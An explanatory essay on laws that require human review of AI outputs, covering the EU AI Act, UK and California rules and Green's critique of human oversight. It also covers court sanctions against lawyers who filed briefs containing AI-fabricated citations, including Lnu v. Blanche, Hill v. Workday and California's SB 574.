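# Legally required human supervision of AI outputs: enforcing the duty and identifying who is accountable

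## What a legal duty to supervise AI requires

Where the law requires human supervision of AI, an organisation may rely on a text, score or recommendation from an AI system only if a person examines it, approves it or is accountable for it. Such requirements now appear in data-protection, health, policing, insurance and employment law, often under the name "human in the loop". Human oversight is a wider term for a person's power and duty to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system produces. The reviewer is the person who examines a particular output, and the sign-off is the recorded act of approving it and accepting responsibility for it.

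Suppose a California clinic uses generative AI to draft replies to patients. A patient writes that her blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy. The software drafts a 200-word answer, and a doctor opens it and clicks "send" four seconds later. Assembly Bill 3030 (California Legislature, 2024) requires AI-generated messages of this kind to carry a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, but exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The clinic relies on the exemption and leaves out the disclaimer.

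The clinic's log of that approval might record which account opened the draft, when the message went out, and that nobody changed the text. Nobody reads 200 words of medical advice in four seconds, so the log would be fair evidence against the doctor. If she had waited ninety seconds, the log would prove very little, because she could have spent that time comparing the draft with the patient's chart or answering the telephone.

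### Four forms of the duty

The most familiar form of required supervision is human approval before an output takes effect. For federal decisions with a high or very high impact, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires that humans be able to intervene at points during the process and that a human make the final decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) includes the directive in its survey of such policies.

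Other laws allow fully automated decisions but give the affected person a right to request human review afterwards. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation that takes a significant decision about someone by solely automated means must tell that person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu 2026, *Automated decision-making*). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the British regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. Green objects that requiring people to request review puts the burden on those whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom have neither the means nor the knowledge to use the right.

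A legal duty can also apply at an earlier stage, by requiring organisations to build and staff a system so that people can oversee it. The EU AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses that the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or rights, such as hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system professionally, must then assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains. A company that ranks job applicants by software would need both a tool whose rankings a recruiter can overrule and a recruiter with the skills, training and authority to overrule them. These obligations apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027.

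*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer under Article 14 stands outside the default chain of decisions and can intervene without taking part in each one. A company could therefore involve a person in every decision and still fail the Article 14 standard if that person did little more than pass the outputs along.

Assembly Bill 3030 belongs to the last group, in which review earns an exemption from some other obligation. California's privacy rules on automated decision-making work the same way. They do not apply to decisions made with "human involvement", which, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, means a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the decision. Such an exemption gives an organisation a direct reason to claim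 review that never took place. The patient is the person best placed to complain, but if she sees no disclaimer, she has no reason to suspect that software wrote her doctor's advice.

### Nominal and substantive review

Nominal review consists of a signature, a click or a written policy, without real examination of the content. Substantive review is examination of the content by someone with the knowledge, time, information and authority to change or reject it. Legislators usually mean substantive review, and often call it "meaningful". The British statute treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a company cannot avoid the rules on such decisions by having someone approve them without examining them.

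The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a human can really influence the decision before it is applied, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. California's privacy test also requires the reviewer to consider information other than the output itself. Neither test sets a minimum review time, although a reviewer can hardly weigh an output in four seconds. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists both time and the freedom to refuse approval as conditions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that case-by-case control turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

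Willingness to disagree is the hardest condition to observe, because it is a disposition that cannot be judged from a single approval. European and British guidance that Green reviews contains a rough test, under which decisions should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But reviewers can have good reason to agree often. If a system errs once in a thousand outputs, a flawless reviewer will approve the other 999.

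A reviewer who meets the formal conditions may still succumb to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Green distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert, as when the doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction that the draft does not mention. In an error of commission, the person follows incorrect advice against contrary evidence, as when the draft recommends a dose that the chart in front of the doctor rules out. Neither error requires laziness or bad faith, and studies that Green cites found that the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify. The EU AI Act names automation bias, and Andrews reports in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that overseers have to remain aware of it and be able to override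 or stop the system.

The difference between nominal review and automation bias matters for enforcement because it affects who is at fault. A regulator can punish nominal review as a failure of conduct. But a reviewer who sincerely tries can still miss errors because of automation bias, and the fault may then lie with whoever designed the review screen, set the quota or chose to rely on a human check at all.

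### What an enforcer has to establish

A regulator or court that wants to act on a missing or superficial review must establish whether review was required, whether a particular person carried it out, and whether that person's work was adequate.

Whether the law required review depends on the scope of the rule. The Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over physicians who violate Assembly Bill 3030, notes that the disclaimer requirement covers only communications involving patients' clinical information. A message rescheduling an appointment needs neither a disclaimer nor a doctor's review. Scope is harder to settle in other regimes. The British right to human intervention arises only if the original decision lacked meaningful human involvement. An employer who says that a manager looked at every rejection is therefore denying that the safeguards ever applied, and whether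 the manager's involvement was adequate has to be settled first. The boundary also causes problems in practice, and a draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), will inform a statutory code of practice.

Identifying who reviewed an output is difficult because a log identifies only the account used. Colleagues share passwords, and assistants clear queues under a supervisor's name. The California exemption also requires the reader to hold a licence or certificate, so a receptionist's review does not qualify, however careful. Proving that nobody reviewed an output is even harder, since a system that stores only the final approval produces the same entry whether or not anyone read the output.

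Most of the difficulty lies in adequacy. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a 2026 discussion on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Phiri imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation and asks what the hospital could demonstrate six months later. The hospital could probably show that the override happened, but it would less often be able to show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the screen displayed, which version of the model was running and whether there was still a chance to intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision and can't be recovered through later paperwork. These are practitioners' opinions and not the Commission's reading of the Act, but the point about lost evidence holds under any of the four forms of duty.

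The outcome of the case does not by itself show whether the doctor reviewed the message. She may have reviewed a harmful message carefully and missed the error, or sent a correct one without reviewing it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, disputes the assumption behind these duties that people can review AI outputs adequately if the law is strict enough. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful.

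Green finds flaws in each approach. A restriction on solely automated decisions, read literally, no longer applies once an agency adds any human to the process, so agencies have an incentive to add a nominal one. Discretion works little better, because people are bad at judging the quality of algorithmic advice and will reject good recommendations and accept poor ones. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain more people, and their departures are harsher when the defendant is Black. None of the policies defines meaningful oversight, and its usual components are inadequate. Officials in high-stakes settings can generally override the algorithm already, and explanations of an output can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong.

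Green's second, more political conclusion is that if the human check does not work, a policy that requires it makes a flawed system look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score that may not change any sentence has no use, and one that may change sentences leaves judges to correct errors they are poor at spotting. Oversight policies also let agency leaders and vendors pass the blame to front-line staff. *Humanwashing* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AI developers who offer a human in the loop as an assurance.

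Green would reverse the burden of proof rather than remove the humans and leave the algorithms running. He would presume that human oversight does not work until evidence shows otherwise. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be off limits however good the supervision. The agency would also have to produce evidence that people can perform the oversight it proposes, first from laboratory experiments with laypeople and then from tests with the practitioners who will use the tool. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system went into use, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

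Green's argument is strong for the systems he studied, but it has limits. He concedes that better design may improve oversight, for instance by making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, and he cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff caught many erroneous scores. His evidence also comes largely from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which nobody can check on the day of the bail hearing. But a reader can check much of an AI-drafted document against a chart, a recording or a law library. Reviewers of documents therefore have a weaker excuse that they were unable to catch errors, and the question becomes whether anyone gave them time to check and whether they used it.

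### Which job the human is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop*, the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) share much of Green's pessimism about careless lawmaking and cite his survey, but they start from the complaint that legislators rarely say what the human is for. Many legislators, they argue, assume that adding a person to a machine yields the strengths of both. They call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". In practice the combination creates failures of its own, such as a bungled handover to a driver less than a second before a crash. The article distinguishes nine roles for the human, and one person may fill several.

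| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the individual case, counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or contest |
| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of judgement by machine alone |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility for the result |
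| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
| Friction | Slow the process down |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

A reviewer's role determines what they need, and therefore what an enforcer should look for. A reviewer whose role is to correct errors must be able to change the result. One whose role is to justify a decision needs insight into how the system reached it, but not necessarily the power to change it. One who merely absorbs liability needs no power at all, which is why Crootof and colleagues are suspicious of that arrangement. They consider responsibility legitimate where the human has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision.

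Much of Green's evidence concerns the corrective role. It leaves open whether human involvement slows a process down, and whether a person refused a benefit gains something from hearing the reasons from another person. Even on correction, the evidence is mixed. A later audit of Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not account for the whole gap. Review was also a poor safeguard, since nearly half of the accusations were wrong even with it.

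The most natural reading of Assembly Bill 3030 gives the doctor a corrective role, since her review replaces a warning to the patient. On that reading, she must compare the draft with what she knows about the patient, and her name on the message is not enough evidence that she did. If legislators would rather not rank the possible roles themselves, Crootof and colleagues suggest requiring a system's designers or users to declare what the human supervisor is supposed to do. A well-defended declaration could earn lighter scrutiny, while a refusal or an inaccurate declaration could lead to a fine or a presumption of bad faith in later litigation.

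## The lawyer who signs: LNU v. Blanche and invented citations

American courts enforced a duty of this kind long before anyone drafted with AI. A lawyer who signs a brief, the written argument a party files with a court, is responsible for its contents no matter who wrote it. Generative AI makes this duty easier to breach because it can produce convincing citations to decisions that no court issued. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that the first prominent instance in the federal courts was *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explained who is at fault when such a citation reaches a judge, and why.

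### How the brief reached the court

A family seeking asylum had asked the court to review a Board of Immigration Appeals decision against them. Their lawyers worked at Sethi Law Group, a California immigration firm that employed unlicensed law graduates to write its briefs. An attorney prepared the statement of facts, and a graduate wrote the legal argument and found the supporting cases. Mike Singh Sethi, apparently the firm's managing attorney, "reviewed" the brief and signed it, but no licensed attorney read the cases the graduate had cited. Sethi and his colleague William Rounds later told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" during such a review.

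Two of the cases cited in the opening brief, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", do not exist. The brief also attributed quotations to two real decisions that do not contain them. In the reply brief, Sethi cited a real case, *Singh v. Gonzales*, for the point that minor translation errors should not destroy an asylum seeker's credibility. *Singh* concerned a motion to reopen a case after the deadline and did not discuss that question.

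Sethi and Rounds said that their firm prohibited generative AI and required its writers to check every citation, but they never gave the court a written copy of this policy. They eventually conceded that a writer had probably used AI. A senior lawyer signed the filing even though no licensed lawyer had looked up the cases it cited. The review was therefore nominal, although the profession has required substantive review for generations.

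### Liability at signing and filing

The Ninth Circuit held that any violation occurs when a lawyer signs and files a brief, not when researching or drafting it, and it did not punish anyone for using AI. Federal appellate rules require one of a party's attorneys to sign every brief. Under a December 2025 advisory note to the Ninth Circuit's rules, the signature attests that the signer has reviewed the filing and is responsible for its accuracy. The judges took this to mean that the signer must read the authorities cited and make sure they are real, correctly attributed and fairly described.

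The court in *LNU v. Blanche* drew heavily on the California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment case in which 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The California judges held that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible attorney "has not personally read and verified". Noland's lawyer had written first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and run the results through other AI platforms to look for errors. He admitted he had not read the enhanced versions before filing them.

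Because liability attaches to the signature, a court can identify the accountable person without reconstructing how the document came about. The Ninth Circuit did not have to establish which program the graduate used, or whether Sethi knew about it. Only Sethi's name was on the briefs, so only Sethi had breached the filing rules. Rounds, who argued the appeal but had not signed, was at fault for what he told the judges. Nor could Sethi shift the blame to the graduate, since his signature vouched for the brief regardless of how his staff had prepared it. (The judges mentioned a supervisor's separate liability for subordinates only in a footnote.)

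A citation to a nonexistent case comes close to proving that the lawyer who signed the brief did not check it, even though a signature alone is not proof that he read anything. The California Court of Appeal reasoned that a lawyer who had looked up the cases would have discovered the problem, as the judges did. A court can therefore infer the failure to check from the brief and a law library, without a log of what the lawyer opened and for how long. The clinic doctor who approves an AI-drafted message in ninety seconds leaves no comparable evidence.

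Correct citations, however, do not prove that a lawyer read them. If the graduate's citations had all been correct, Sethi would still have breached the same duty to read them, but the brief would have looked like a careful lawyer's work.

### Fabrications and inaccuracies

The Ninth Circuit divides AI errors in legal writing into two types. A fabrication is a case or quotation that does not exist. An inaccuracy is a claim about a real authority that is wrong or that the authority does not support, such as the reply brief's use of *Singh*. Fabrications are more notorious, but the judges thought that inaccuracies might do the profession more harm in the long run. Anyone with a legal database can discover within minutes that "Eduardo v. Garland" is not in it, but they would have to read *Singh* to discover that it does not discuss translation errors in the way claimed. Some inaccuracies are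 also hard to distinguish from ordinary poor reasoning, which is not misconduct.

One of the replacement citations shows how much work checking a citation can take. Rounds maintained that *Udo v. Garland*, a real case, supported the brief's argument about reports on conditions in an applicant's home country. He said the agency in *Udo* should have considered statements from relatives even though the relatives had misnamed the hotel where the persecution took place. The judges reread the decision and found that Udo himself had given the wrong name, and that the relatives' statements were not about conditions in the country. They had to compare Rounds's account with the decision point by point before they could call it a gross mischaracterisation.

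Elrod writes that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. In her own case, in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. In one of those misstatements, the lawyer cited a decision as having reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. Even research tools made for lawyers produce errors. The Ninth Circuit cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which tools from Westlaw and Lexis gave hallucinated answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of queries in 2024, counting inaccuracies as well as fabrications. The judges acknowledged that the rates may have fallen since.

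Software can take over part of the checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether AI models could find errors in 1,300 short texts, most of them excerpts from appellate briefs filed before 2022. The researchers inserted errors into half of those excerpts. The best system, GPT-5 with search tools, reliably detected nonexistent cases and case names that did not match their citations. It caught 83 per cent of misrepresented holdings but only 53 per cent of wrong page references, and it raised many false alarms. A lawyer using it would still have to read a good number of cases, as signing a filing already requires.

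Some lawyers have left all the checking to AI, including Noland's lawyer and the defence lawyer in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). The *Flycatcher* lawyer said he had put his brief through three rounds of AI review, but 14 of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

If checking software removed every invented case before filing, fewer bad authorities would reach judges, but courts would also lose obvious proof that a signer had read nothing. The remaining errors would mostly be inaccuracies about real cases, and a lawyer accused of not reading a case could answer that he had read it and understood it differently.

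### The penalty and the price of denial

The Ninth Circuit ordered Sethi and Rounds to pay $2,500 each and suspended both from practice before it for six months, starting ten days after the order. Within ten days, they had to give a copy of the order to every attorney in their firm and to the client, opposing counsel and presiding judge in each of their pending state and federal cases. They had a further 24 hours to certify that they had done so. The court also sent the order to the State Bar of California for any further proceedings.

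For two years, every filing by Sethi, Rounds or any other attorney at the firm must include a statement, under penalty of perjury, disclosing whether generative AI was used and naming the tool. The statement must also certify that the signing attorney has personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations refer to existing authority. This last requirement covers fabrications but not inaccuracies, so a lawyer could truthfully certify a brief that cites *Singh* for something *Singh* does not discuss, although the lawyer's ordinary signature still covers that error.

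The Fifth Circuit once proposed a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its text for accuracy. Several commenters said existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped the proposal. A certificate adds little to the duty, but a lawyer who has certified that he reviewed the text himself can't easily say later that he thought someone else was checking it.

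The court was severe in *Lnu* largely because of what the lawyers did after Rounds found the two invented cases. Sethi filed a motion that called them "typographical errors" and proposed replacing them with real cases that had similar names, *Udo v. Garland* for "Eduardo" and *Lai v. Holder* for "Lay". At oral argument Rounds said three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". The judges could not see how a typing slip would change a case's name, volume and page numbers at once. They inferred that the lawyers had chosen the replacements to hide where the originals came from. Even after the court ordered both men to explain themselves, Sethi filed a correction in another appeal that described invented cases only as "errors".

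The Ninth Circuit said it disciplined the lawyers so severely, and in particular suspended them, because of this repeated lack of candour. Had they disclosed the AI use in the first motion and apologised for not checking, it wrote, "lesser sanctions may have been warranted". It did not say what those would have been, but *Noland* offers a rough comparison. The brief in that case contained many more fabrications, and the lawyer initially played them down as isolated irregularities. But he admitted relying on AI, and the court accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone. He paid $10,000, and the court notified the State Bar but did not suspend him. In *Fletcher* the lawyer paid $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the sanction would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

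These rulings give lawyers a strong reason to confess once caught, but less reason to read the cited cases before filing. A lawyer who skips the reading and promptly admits it risks a fine that many firms could afford.

In a decision published in October 2026, *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi* (Mullane, 2026), the Board of Immigration Appeals also suspended Sethi for the same six months from practice before the Board, the immigration courts and the Department of Homeland Security. He had disputed the finding that he knowingly misled the Ninth Circuit, but the Board refused to lift the suspension while that court's order stood.

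The Ninth Circuit had ruled in his clients' favour in November 2025, and the disciplinary order did not change that result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *O.C. immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors* (2026). In *Flycatcher*, however, the judge entered a default judgment against the client after its lawyer filed false citations in three submissions.

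### How invented cases come to light

The government's lawyers answered the opening brief in *Lnu* without mentioning that two of the cases it cited did not exist. Rounds noticed only when he was preparing for an oral argument that both sides had asked the court to skip. He might not have looked if the judges had agreed to decide the case without argument. The judges then found further errors and checked Sethi's briefs in two other pending appeals, where they found five more citations to nonexistent cases, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again.

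In *Noland*, too, the opposing side appears to have learned of the fabrications only from the court. Partly for that reason, the judges declined to make Noland's lawyer pay the opposing side anything. By contrast, the lawyer who reported the false citations in *Flycatcher* recovered $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

Other courts have gone further in criticising lawyers who miss an opponent's invented citations, according to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*. A Minnesota judge found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but imposed no sanction because the lawyer had cited no false cases himself. In a California dispute over shared custody of a dog, one side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer missed them and put them into a draft order, which the trial judge adopted. The appeals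 court agreed that the trial judge had been wrong to rely on them, but held that the party seeking shared custody had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

Thomas Wilkinson, who sits on the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a slippery slope. He has a point about liability, because such a lawyer has signed nothing false. But the opposing lawyer is usually the best person available to catch errors, having a professional reason to read the brief closely and a client who gains if it is wrong. Courts can reward that work by withholding or awarding costs, as in *Noland* and *Flycatcher*, without treating a failure to notice as misconduct.

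Enforcement sometimes works as intended. The city of Cleveland told a court that four cases in Arleesha Wilson's brief did not exist, and she eventually admitted drafting it with AI. The Ohio Supreme Court has suspended her indefinitely, according to WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026). The court also found that she had made false statements to a judge and misrepresented seven real cases.

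### Whether sanctions deter

The usual measure of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions worldwide. A decision must generally find or imply that a party relied on material invented by AI, and must discuss the AI use more than in passing. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill, a legal-data company that analysed the entries. American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October. The daily rate in 2026 was more than twice that of 2025.

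The list is incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges do not always mention the ones they notice, and that most rulings come from state trial courts, whose decisions are hard to search. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and only 116 of the 587 involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Among the entries involving lawyers that give a sum of money, the median is $3,000. In most of these entries nobody has identified the AI tool, but the courts acted anyway.

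A rising count does not prove that sanctions have no effect. Lawyers are using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Nobody knows how many briefs are written with AI, so the share of them with invented citations could be falling while the total rises. Judges may also be looking harder for invented citations. Because a decision can come long after the filing it concerns, the 2026 figures are weak evidence of how lawyers have responded to *Lnu*.

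The count shows that publicity and a few fines have not made the problem disappear. In February 2026 Elrod wrote that it "shows no sign of abating", despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. Better models had not solved it either, at least by late 2025. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The invented or mismatched share fell from about 25 per cent in the early models to 1.23 per cent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less familiar ones, so the person who signs has more to read.

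Ignorance of AI's errors explains fewer and fewer of these filings. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose law clerk had caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Other lawyers have told courts that they lacked the time to check, and a fine doesn't give them more time.

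## The lawyer who supervises: Hill v. Workday and California's SB 574

A rule that punishes whoever signed a brief does not clearly apply to a partner who runs the firm but neither drafted nor signed it. Yet that partner often has more influence than the signer over whether anyone checks the citations, because he hires the staff, chooses the software and decides how much time a filing gets. In *Hill v. Workday*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) sanctioned such a partner for failing to supervise. Five months later, California enacted Senate Bill 574, which makes citation checking a statutory duty and makes law firms share responsibility for some failures.

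### A brief the managing partner never read

Anthony Hill was suing his former employer, Workday. On 21 July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter about discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange evidence. Hill's lawyers cited a case that does not exist, *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*, and misrepresented the holding of a real one. The signature block listed two lawyers from Webb Law Group, Katherine Cervantes and Lenden Webb, but only Cervantes signed. Webb owned the firm and supervised her.

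The firm used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw. Webb later said he had read the publisher's accuracy disclaimer, but that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the program could hallucinate.

When Magistrate Judge Peter Kang demanded an explanation, Cervantes filed a declaration the same day and attended the hearing, but Webb did neither. Kang sanctioned Cervantes in September 2025 and ordered Webb to describe his responsibility for supervising her. Webb replied only after a further order in October. He said he had not thought the first order was directed at him because he had not researched or drafted the letter. At a hearing in November, he conceded that he had not read the letter, checked it or supervised Cervantes's use of the AI tool.

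That concession was the main evidence against him. An invented case is strong proof that the signer did not look it up, as in *LNU v. Blanche*, but it is weak evidence of what her manager did, because a well-run firm can still employ someone who ignores its rules. Kang established the failure of supervision by making the supervisor account for his own conduct.

### Sanctions without Rule 11

Federal judges usually punish false citations under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs, files, submits or later advocates a paper certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the law. But Rule 11(d) exempts discovery motions. Kang quoted *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 decision from Alabama, which called the exemption an apparent "unintended anomaly". The drafters expected the discovery rules to deal with misconduct in such motions, but those rules provide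 no basis for punishing false statements of law. Even without the exemption, Rule 11 would have been hard to apply to Webb, whose only visible connection with the letter was his printed name.

Kang relied instead on the court's inherent authority and its local rules. The local rules require every lawyer who practises in the court to meet California's standards of professional conduct, and a breach can lead to sanctions. A federal judge could therefore enforce the state's rule on supervision without waiting for the State Bar, the agency that licenses and disciplines California lawyers.

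### What a supervisor must do

California's rule 5.1 requires a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to adopt measures that give reasonable assurance that its lawyers follow the professional rules. Direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that each lawyer they supervise complies. A manager or supervisor can breach these duties without knowing of any misconduct. Knowledge matters when deciding whether they are also responsible for the other lawyer's violation, which is a more serious liability. They are responsible if, for example, they learned of the violation in time to limit the damage and failed to act.

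Webb was at fault for failing to supervise, though nobody suggested that he knew about the invented case. California courts treat that failure as distinct from a junior lawyer's failure to do competent work. Kang could therefore sanction both lawyers over the same citation, and neither could avoid sanctions by blaming the other.

He also described the supervisor's duty more strictly than rule 5.1 does, writing that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every pleading and check its citations. A partner with forty associates could hardly do that, and might reasonably argue that training, spot checks and a second reader for each brief satisfy the rule's duty of "reasonable efforts". The stricter duty is easier to justify for someone like Webb, who was counsel of record, meaning he was formally listed in the case as one of Hill's lawyers.

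Kang's analysis of the supervisor's role drew on *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research*, an Oklahoma federal decision of October 2025 that set out a three-part framework for sanctions over AI-invented authorities. The part that concerned Webb, "accountability and supervision", covers the conduct of supervising lawyers and the firm's safeguards against a repeat. The *Mattox* court considered the firm's culture as well as the drafter's conduct. It sanctioned three supervising attorneys who had failed to read the pleadings and had no firm policy on AI, and it treated the lack of a policy as a reason to hold the firm responsible. The judge told one of the three, who was serving as local counsel, that his name had given the pleadings a legitimacy they did not deserve.

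However, a policy is not a complete defence. In *Johnson* the firm was large and well regarded, trained its lawyers and had rules on AI. Even so, a partner who led the practice group let two motions be filed under his name without checking the citations, several of which ChatGPT had invented. The court considered a fine insufficient, so it publicly reprimanded the lawyers involved, removed them from the case and made them send the order to their clients, opponents and judges in other matters. The two decisions suggest that lacking a policy counts heavily against a manager, but that having one gives him little protection if he ignores it himself.

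### Webb's penalty

Kang ordered Webb to pay $1,001 and barred the firm from paying it for him. Webb also had to take four hours of in-person training, at least two of them on supervising junior staff, and send the court's orders and his responses to every attorney and paralegal in the firm.

Webb had called the false citation a "single and isolated event". Kang rejected this as an excuse but gave him credit for accepting responsibility and for changes at the firm, including weekly training sessions, citation-checking software and an instruction to compare every cited authority with its source. Webb had also taken ten of his staff to a legal technology conference in Boston.

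Kang still had "some lingering concern" because Webb had described no specific procedure for personally checking the briefs filed under his name. The criticism is a good one, since a firm can easily document training without changing who reads the cases.

### Keeping the prompts

Kang's standing order for his civil cases deals with evidence more directly. It requires anyone who uses an AI tool to prepare a filing to keep records that can prove compliance with the order if the court asks. One example it gives is "keeping records of all prompts or inquiries" submitted to outside tools.

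A prompt history might show that a lawyer asked a chatbot for supporting cases an hour before the deadline, or asked it to repair citations she already suspected were false. To show that she then read the decisions, she would need other records, such as her search history in a legal database or notes on the cases. The standing order is broad enough to require such records, since it gives prompts only as an example of what to keep. Kang did not base Webb's sanction on missing records, so *Hill* leaves open how complete a lawyer's records must be.

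### Heads of chambers and managing partners in England

The English High Court had addressed managers in June 2025, in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which it heard together with another case involving false citations. The judges said guidance on AI was not enough by itself. They called for practical and effective measures from leaders, including managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers, the groups in which self-employed barristers practise. Those measures must ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and complies with their duties when using AI. The judges warned that in future cases of this kind, the court would ask whether the leaders had met that responsibility.

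The barrister in *Ayinde* was still in training, and the court also wanted her regulator to consider how her chambers had supervised her and allocated her work. The English approach resembles the part of rule 5.1 on firm-wide measures. It can make leaders accountable even when their names are not on the document, which Kang's reasoning about counsel of record cannot do, but it does not require them to read every filing. A head of chambers would need to show what the measures were and whether barristers followed them.

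### What SB 574 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In January 2026, its author, State Senator Tom Umberg, had added the AI provisions to a bill about housing approvals. No legislator voted against it on the floor of either chamber, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, votes and committee analyses.

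The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), adds AI duties to the State Bar Act, which governs the legal profession. Attorneys who use generative AI in legal work must take reasonable steps to verify its output, including all citations to cases and statutes, and to correct errors in any material they use. They must also keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorised people can access, and tell the court about any use of generative AI in the papers they file.

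The same part of the law forbids an attorney to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI but doesn't define delegation. Erin Fraser, a trusts and estates lawyer whose objections appear in ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide whether to put personal citation verification into statute*, thinks the ban could be "an existential threat" to some legal AI products. He argues that lawyers may normally delegate work if they supervise it, whereas this sentence prohibits delegation outright and might extend to research and drafting. *SB 574 Advances* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, predicts that the ban will do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool.

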